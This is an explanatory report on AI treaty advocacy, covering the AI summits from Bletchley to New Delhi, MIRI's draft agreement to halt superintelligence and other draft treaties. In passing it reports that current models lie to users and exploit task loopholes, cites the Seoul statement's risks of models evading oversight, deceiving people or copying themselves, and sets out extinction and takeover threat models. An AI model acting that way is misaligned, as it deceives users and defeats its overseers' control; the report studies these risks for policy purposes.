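# How advocates of an AI treaty turned from summits to draft agreements and national campaigns

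## What treaty advocates want, and how the AI summits changed

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Since 2023, a loose collection of researchers and campaigners has been asking governments for a binding international treaty that would impose strict limits or, in many versions, a halt, meaning a legally enforced stop to development that leads towards superintelligence. A halt would leave today's AI in use, along with narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task.

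Treaty advocates first placed many of their hopes in the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Since 2025 they have put most of their visible effort into drafting their own treaty texts, campaigning to win over national lawmakers, and making appeals at the United Nations.

Five groups matter most here. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, has written a long draft agreement, a treaty text that a private group publishes without government backing. ControlAI, a non-profit under Andrea Miotti, briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks them to support its campaign in public. The Future of Life Institute, an older and richer non-profit, organised a statement in late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence and drew tens of thousands of signatures. PauseAI is a grassroots movement that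 protests and lobbies for a global pause. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, among them the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), ask for less than a halt. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would forbid outright.

The groups don't all define superintelligence the same way either. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the document behind its lawmaker campaign, defines it as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, a much higher bar.

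### The case for a treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that presents MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues begin the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction with the way companies make AI. They say a modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. They add that today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it.

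People could survive a chatbot with goals its makers never intended, but Scher and colleagues worry about the point at which AI takes over AI research, because the resulting feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. If such a system had unintended goals, it might kill everyone, either on purpose (to stop people from building a rival AI, for example) or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

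The argument depends mostly on the step from misbehaving chatbots to extinction, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to prove it. They offer general intuitions and rely on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. These figures combine extinction with lesser disasters, and there is no track record to check them against. But even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify acting, since nuclear regulators already impose strict rules against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

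Advocates want a treaty rather than a national ban because a country that stops alone gets overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. PauseAI argues that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on training. So the agreement has to cover every country, and it needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

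Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that such checking is feasible for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines for making them. The data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti expects checking to get harder, possibly within a few years, as algorithms improve and hardware becomes smaller and more efficient. This is a large part of why the advocates are in a hurry.

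The same bottlenecks complicate the claim that no country can do anything alone. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists a second route to a pause, which is to persuade ASML, TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia to stop supplying the industry, or to persuade the governments that have power over those companies. The Dutch government would matter a great deal on that route, though the Netherlands is far from leading in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Few other countries have such a bottleneck.

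Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of a halt: it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. How much these matter depends on how hard one thinks it is to make AI safe. A reader commenting on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), an essay by Alfour, who originated ControlAI's plan, objected that informed people disagree about the risk of losing control, and that if controlling AI turns out to be fairly easy, open and decentralised AI is safer than giving governments the power to suppress it. A treaty advocate has to think that control is hard, or at least that nobody should bet on it being easy.

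### From Bletchley to New Delhi

PauseAI cared about summits because treaties require governments to meet and negotiate. In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, it argues that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." The group's first goal was to get any government to hold one. Britain announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after PauseAI's first protest. PauseAI points to this timing, but it is weak evidence that the protest led to the summit.

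Advocates made large demands before the Bletchley summit. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* describes the hoped-for result as a treaty to pause AI development until people understand the risks better, and its model agenda ends with negotiating that treaty. PauseAI also called a protest at the Bletchley gates for the opening day. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a smaller group, paid for billboards in London that asked for a pause. It also reported on a larger campaign by ControlAI, which included a YouGov poll in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

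Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. The signatories recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named problems of control among the causes. They promised to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies", accepting that national approaches might differ, but they did not agree to any limits. PauseAI called the declaration an important first step but far from enough. That seems about right, because the governments acknowledged the danger in writing but left each government to decide what to do about it.

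The texts from the Seoul summit in May 2024 were less dramatic and more specific. The Australian Government republished them together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described two kinds of "severe risks". A model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

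This text came closer than any other in the series to setting a limit that governments might one day enforce, but it had weaknesses. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). Safety now shared the agenda with innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments, but PauseAI had been protesting to get ministers to attend, which some had not planned to do, and to open talks on a pause.

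France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Before the event, PauseAI noted on its summit page that the word "Safety" had been dropped, that safety would be one of five tracks, and that the kind of international rules it wanted looked "increasingly unlikely" to result. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a shift from safety towards AI adoption. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

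About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. It commended the two earlier summits and called for safe and trustworthy AI, but it did not mention catastrophic or severe harm or set any of the thresholds that ministers had hoped for at Seoul. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley".

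The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the British government's complaint that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Treaty advocates had similar criticisms. Observers attributed the American refusal to other objections, partly to the language on diversity and inclusivity.

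For the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, PauseAI asked for less than it had at Bletchley. Its petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026), called for binding safety standards and for red lines on things such as uncontrolled self-improvement, and gathered a little under 4,000 signatures. The summit's declaration contains neither. The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", while the Bletchley text uses "risk" or "risks" more than fifteen times. The New Delhi paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

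Nearly everyone signed the New Delhi Declaration. News reports at the close counted 86 or 88 endorsers, and the ministry's later list has 90 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says many had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape the AI era. Middle powers are states with real diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Britain, Canada and Germany. In Fortune's account, they came away with a good deal of investment but little that was binding.

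The United States and China have both signed the main text only twice, at the first summit and the fourth. The first, at Bletchley in 2023, shows that their agreements need not be empty, since the text they signed used the word "catastrophic". By 2025, the hosts wanted to talk about other subjects and the administration in Washington had changed. Treaty advocates, whose plan needs both countries, can take mild encouragement from Bletchley, though the present situation is discouraging.

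The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the aims as prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The wording includes safety again, but as a matter of how people use AI. The announcement does not address whether companies should build superintelligence. The red-lines organisers' deadline will have passed six months before the summit.

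### When the advocates changed venue, and why

The summits' move away from catastrophic risk only partly explains why advocates turned to other routes, because some of that work began earlier and PauseAI never left the summits. A private author had already drafted a treaty in 2023 to cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. ControlAI counts the results of its lawmaker campaign from December 2024, two months before the Paris summit. PauseAI petitioned the New Delhi summit, then called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February to demand that the EU open treaty negotiations. Later in 2026, its chief executive, Fournes, urged Britain in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* to convene a new summit for a pause treaty, citing Bletchley as the precedent.

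The balance of effort changed, and new groups and projects grew up outside the summits, some of them under way before the summits had badly disappointed anyone. "Shift" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that everyone left the summits.

The advocates' own explanations support this. In his essay, Alfour gives a reason unrelated to the summits. He writes that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, while other AI policy organisations avoided the subject for fear of looking extreme. The obvious remedy was to go and tell the policymakers. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that ControlAI began with short campaigns, one around Bletchley and others on EU law and deepfakes, partly to get its funding going. Neither the Direct Institutional Plan nor Andrea Miotti's account of ControlAI's results (2026) mentions the summits.

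MIRI has a different reason for drafting. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they want a text ready when world leaders decide to act. PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes argue for building a mass movement because governance efforts are more likely to succeed with one behind them (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Elsewhere, Fournes argues that if a president acts overnight without public backing, the next president can undo it just as fast.

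None of these gives the summits' failure as the reason for the move. PauseAI's New Delhi petition comes closest. It calls the trend from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" grim, but concludes that delegations should reverse course. Disappointment probably played some part. RUSI describes a safety community that came to Paris expecting governments to respect what Bletchley had started, and PauseAI was already gloomy about Paris before ControlAI's outreach began. But the claim that the summits' decline caused the new campaigns is an inference from timing, and the timing fits poorly for ControlAI, the largest of the lawmaker campaigns.

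Each campaign has a theory of change, the steps by which it expects its work to achieve its goal. ControlAI expects that briefing lawmakers will lead governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security, then to pass national prohibitions, and finally to form a coalition of countries strong enough to make and enforce a treaty. PauseAI expects protest and public pressure to make politicians feel responsible enough to start negotiations. Both theories end with governments negotiating, so by the advocates' own account, the national work is preparation for a better summit.

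Any step in this chain can fail, but the one most in doubt is leverage, meaning how far success in a given venue changes what the states and companies building frontier AI do. Even if every member of the British Parliament publicly supported a ban, OpenAI, in San Francisco, could keep training models as before unless events in London changed American policy or the company's own plans.

The advocates' turn away from summits can be read as a sound change of strategy or as a retreat. On the first reading, governments signed weak texts because few people in them understood the danger or heard about it from voters, and no summit was going to fix that. On the second, backbenchers in London and Ottawa agree to meetings, and UN delegates listen, because none of them decides what happens in an American or Chinese data centre. The second reading would be more plausible from the start if the campaigns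 had begun purely as a fallback from failed summits. But ControlAI, at least, began from a separate claim, that lawmakers did not know about the danger and would act if told. The fairer test is whether that claim is true, and especially whether lawmakers act once they are told.

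## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

On 18 November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement that governments could sign, in a paper by Scher and colleagues. The draft has fifteen articles, each followed by notes that explain the team's choices and cite earlier treaties with similar provisions. The team offers the draft as one way to implement the prohibition that the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for.

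The draft had already changed considerably by then. In August 2025 Scher gave a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, about a version with sixteen articles. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. That version would create an international agency under a council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would make most decisions by majority vote. The November text keeps the same limits on training but gives the power to two countries.

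Both texts define superintelligence as any AI so superhuman in its thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is narrower than the usual definition, and no inspector could safely test for it. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreement's limits is trying to build superintelligence, which makes the limits much more important in practice than the definition.

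### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training and decide which research is too dangerous. The body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

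Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote unless the two founders, the United States and China, enlarged the council. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, so Britain or Canada, if they joined, would be bound by changes that only the founders had voted on.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither would trust an international agency to check on the other. Each would use its own intelligence services for verification, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. The precedents are the American–Soviet missile treaties (the INF Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties), which left checking to the two parties. The council's design draws on the governing board of the International Atomic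 Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

The agreement would also have to cover Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, though China would not accept Taiwan as a party. The team points to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

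### Limits on training and chips

The draft regulates training runs according to the number of operations (FLOP) they use. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train a model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer has to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to supervised review, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval. Above 10^24, training is illegal, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

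The draft sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model. This cap applies mainly to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Since governments can't recall downloaded copies, they can only try to limit how much anyone improves them.

These limits are strict enough that they would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training, and MIRI's cap is the lowest. The team would rather limit what a model can do than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international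 AI agreement* gives the same uncertainty as the reason for caution. The precedents for such limits are the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap ships they already had.

A cap on training is only useful if inspectors know where the chips are. Article V therefore covers every cluster with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster of that size. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and gather them into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are under monitoring. The main precedent is START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

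The technical body would also track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none. Bottlenecks in chip production make this fairly practical. Scher guessed in his talk that about three factories produce nearly all the main processors. Both the tracking and the export limits have precedents. Inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years under the INF Treaty, and Western countries coordinated controls on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

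Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to check how they are being used. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished model because training requires chips to exchange much more data. If inspectors still couldn't be sure how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, but methods for checking AI chips are much less mature. The team relies on an outside estimate that it will take two to five years to develop chips that could securely report their own use, and expects inspectors to need physical access until then.

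Scher and colleagues say such precedents show a measure is politically possible, which doesn't mean it will work for AI. Scher also points out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that AI involves much more money. The market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned to protect the ozone layer was around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion at the time of his talk. The size of a market and the value of a company's shares are different measures, but the gap is large enough to support his point.

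### What sixteen chips can do

If an H100 chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and a developer uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization, and calculate that a training run would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban. Under either set of assumptions, someone with the largest cluster that can legally go undeclared could easily break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban.

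On the first set of assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and one of 100,000 chips in about seven hours. The team thinks inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. It also estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

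The team proposes finding chip clusters by combining many sources, such as sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers. But its own timetable, in an appendix, doesn't fit the 120-day deadline in Article V. Governments would find the clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would need until the second year to find the rest, so the deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

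A thousand hidden chips would not be enough to train a current frontier model. They would take more than nine months to perform 10^25 FLOP, an amount of training that about thirty models had passed by 2025. A modest amount of cheating might therefore be tolerable for a while, as long as nobody finds a way to train more capable models with fewer operations.

### Algorithmic progress

The draft limits the number of operations used to train a model, but developers keep improving their methods and data, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. The paper uses a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years and a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. By then, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and somebody could complete that run in 18 days on sixteen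 unmonitored chips.

The threefold figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and may be much too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match an existing ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the data are averaged. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it will be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

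| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time to a tenfold saving | Time to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The higher figures are open to doubt. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was plausible but overstated the progress in algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, accepts a fall of several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better data. That would make a halt harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge whether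 a company's training data had improved as well as whether its code contained new methods.

The cap on training would itself slow some of this progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some advances are worthwhile only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts the computing power needed for large runs by a factor of 10 to 50, and some other advances help very little in small runs. Researchers who couldn't run large experiments would have trouble finding or using such advances.

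But plenty of useful research needs very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce around half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. So if the team is right about the danger, its agreement has to restrict research as well as chips.

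### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would make inspections easier to avoid. Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which restricted work could continue under monitoring and which would become a crime. The ban would also cover funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

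Many people will find the restrictions on research the hardest part of the agreement to accept. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they say they see no alternative. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. A sudden advance could undermine the agreement with little warning, and a new approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

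Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The precedent is shaky, and Scher considers it still an open question whether the doctrine violates free speech. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on that question.

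Enforcing the ban would depend heavily on monitoring the people who could do the banned research. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that tens of thousands of people at most could contribute to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and be stationed at companies whose legal projects resemble banned ones. A gentler precedent is an international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

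In the 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and automated code review to work best at known companies. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. Even 1% might matter a lot if it included an advance as important as the transformer.

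### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that may be undeclared. The host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country has to accept more than twenty such visits a year. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have no right to refuse them. According to Scher, no member has ever requested one.

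Unlike the chemical treaty, MIRI's version would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, because the Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The version that accompanied the book required only a majority of the fifteen-seat council. The change may make the deal easier for the two powers to accept, but it removes compulsory inspection in the countries where it would matter most. Each would have to rely on its own spies, on informants to whom the draft promises protection and asylum, and on the threat of consequences if the other is caught cheating.

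That threat starts with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The country using force must publicly explain why it acted and under what conditions it will stop, and must not use the action to take territory or change a government. The team cites the Security Council's powers under the UN Charter, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

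One worry is that this gives strong countries a pretext for attacking weak ones. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against threats of this kind, and that written rules deter cheating and make abuse easier to identify. This is a fair reply for conflicts between a great power and a smaller country, but it is less convincing for the most important case, a strike on an American or Chinese data centre, which could start a war between nuclear powers. The council is supposed to review each use of force afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself there too.

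The draft's withdrawal terms would also be hard to enforce. A country can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries may still use force against it if it then tries to build superintelligence. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The INF Treaty, like the draft, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to dismantle its AI industry before withdrawing. The institute mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

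### Surveillance for decades

An agreement that tracks researchers, inspects code and puts most AI chips under supervision could help an authoritarian government. Scher acknowledges that some of his methods could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. They include monitoring software on employees' computers, sting operations and lie detectors.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little to restrain them. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries. Their argument is more convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance now for protection against a distant danger.

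The agreement sets no end date for the halt. The team says that decades may be necessary, but leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. It concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argues that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that governments could always end a long halt early.

Some people who share MIRI's fears would rather keep developing AI slowly under supervision. They argue that more capable systems could help with safety research, and that a halt lasting decades would give governments many chances to abandon it. The team answers that early systems of this kind may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. It thinks nobody should be confident enough in such a plan to bet on it, though it doesn't claim the plan must fail. That seems reasonable,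 but MIRI's plan is also a bet that governments in Washington and Beijing will keep the same promise through many changes of leadership.

### Would it still work in 2026?

The 2025 paper says that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The date mattered because, according to the notes on Article VII, the team judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing AI models could do much to advance superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on stopping new training, and people could keep using the models they had.

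That judgement now looks outdated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers a single company and relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work, so it doesn't show that AI can do the research alone. But a model that leads a quarter of a frontier company's research can clearly help a secret project.

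Scher expects AI to be doing much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. That would undermine the plan to watch a few tens of thousands of experts. A secret project today needs skilled people and chips, but once AI can do the work, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Running a model takes relatively few chips, and Scher doubts that the companies' security could keep out a determined government. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Monitoring research would become easier in one way, because people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

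The cap on training has also become dated. Even if the computing needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, it has fallen by a factor of about 4.3 in the sixteen months since August 2025. A model as good as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would now need about 7 × 10^23, which is below the cap. The technical body could lower the cap, and inspectors would still have to approve the training run, but the safety margin that the team wanted has shrunk.

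If the draft were adopted unchanged in December 2026, it could probably still stop the largest training runs, because those need huge data centres that are hard to hide. It would be much less certain to stop AI from improving in other ways. Inspectors would have to check what people ask existing models to do, or allow only models that can't do AI research. If they could do neither, Article VII would require operators to switch the chips off, and the public would lose some of the AI services that the agreement is supposed to preserve. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would have this effect, so events in 2026 support their argument for acting quickly but weaken their claim that the draft is sufficient.

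The team has kept working on these gaps. MIRI's 2026 publications include work on detecting secret training spread across scattered sites, slowing the connections between chips, and what happens to training limits when developers get better results by letting a model run longer.

### The path to adoption

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt is missing, so they also give a hypothetical example of a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and research at home. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.

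They would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them only in the third stage, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. The remaining stages cover making superintelligence safe and then eventually building it.

The early steps resemble the start of nuclear arms control, and a government could take several of them without believing that AI might kill everyone. But negotiations can be slow, and by the team's own account START I took nine years of intermittent talks. If the computing needed for a given ability falls even threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years, and neither the 16-chip limit nor the cap on training would restrict much by then. The gradual route therefore works only if the two countries move far faster than the START I talks did, or restrict research early.

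MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears. It suggests that a frightening accident, a surge of public support or better-informed policymakers could change things quickly. That is possible, but the drafters control none of these things. The *Summary* names no government that has adopted, sponsored or endorsed the draft. MIRI would have had good reason to mention one, so the omission suggests that none has, though it doesn't prove it.

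## Other draft treaties: caps, triggers and end dates

MIRI's draft is one of several private treaty texts, and the others differ from it on what triggers the restriction, which countries must join and what ends it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals since 2023 and found that most are based on the amount of computing used in training. The proposed thresholds for international rules range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

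### A cap on computing

The lowest of those figures comes from a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil published in 2023. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety rules such as outside audits and risk assessments, and governments would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing a developer used.

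The ban covers possession and use as well as training. Dozens of existing models exceed the upper limit, so governments that adopted the treaty unchanged today would have to withdraw AI that people already rely on. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous AI to need less computing over time, which is a reason to lower it rather than raise it.

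The treaty would take effect sixty days after a second country ratified it. Neither country would have to be the United States or China, so two states with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting any frontier company. A new international agency could lift the ban once it had strong evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, but the treaty only commits the parties to negotiate the creation of that agency.

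Some designs would let a joint international laboratory continue work that companies must stop. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would confine very high-risk AI to such a laboratory and prohibit extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures exist. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would not exempt a joint laboratory.

### PauseAI's proposal

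PauseAI's proposal is a list of measures, without treaty articles. PauseAI (2024) would ban training a general model without guaranteeing its safety if the model had more than 10^12 parameters (weights), used more than 10^25 FLOP, or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. An agency like the IAEA would have to approve large training runs and every release. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Developers can only guess that score before training, and PauseAI has acknowledged that a limit on expected abilities may be hard to enforce.

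The pause would last until developers could guarantee safety and democratic control, and PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. Under PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman system, even if it was safe, or object to its instructions and values. This would give smaller countries a say they lack under MIRI's draft, but it would give the United States and China less reason to sign.

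PauseAI has also changed its mind about how to get a treaty. In 2024 it wanted a summit to produce one for every UN member to sign. In the version of its proposal dated 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, it complained that the summits had produced nothing legally binding and that ordinary treaty-making is slow and prone to vetoes. This is the clearest case of an advocate citing the summits' record as a reason to change method.

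The new process would have to be fast, include both the United States and China, and not let any single country veto it. These demands conflict, because a country whose participation is essential can block the treaty by staying away. PauseAI suggests that a small group of countries could start and others could join later, as with the bans on blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals. A small group could write the rules, but there would be no global pause until the two leading AI powers joined.

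### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, thinks many people find an immediate pause politically unacceptable, so it would rather governments commit now to stopping later. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which TIME first published in late 2024, builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect only if a model shows a dangerous ability. The United States and China would both have to sign the treaty.

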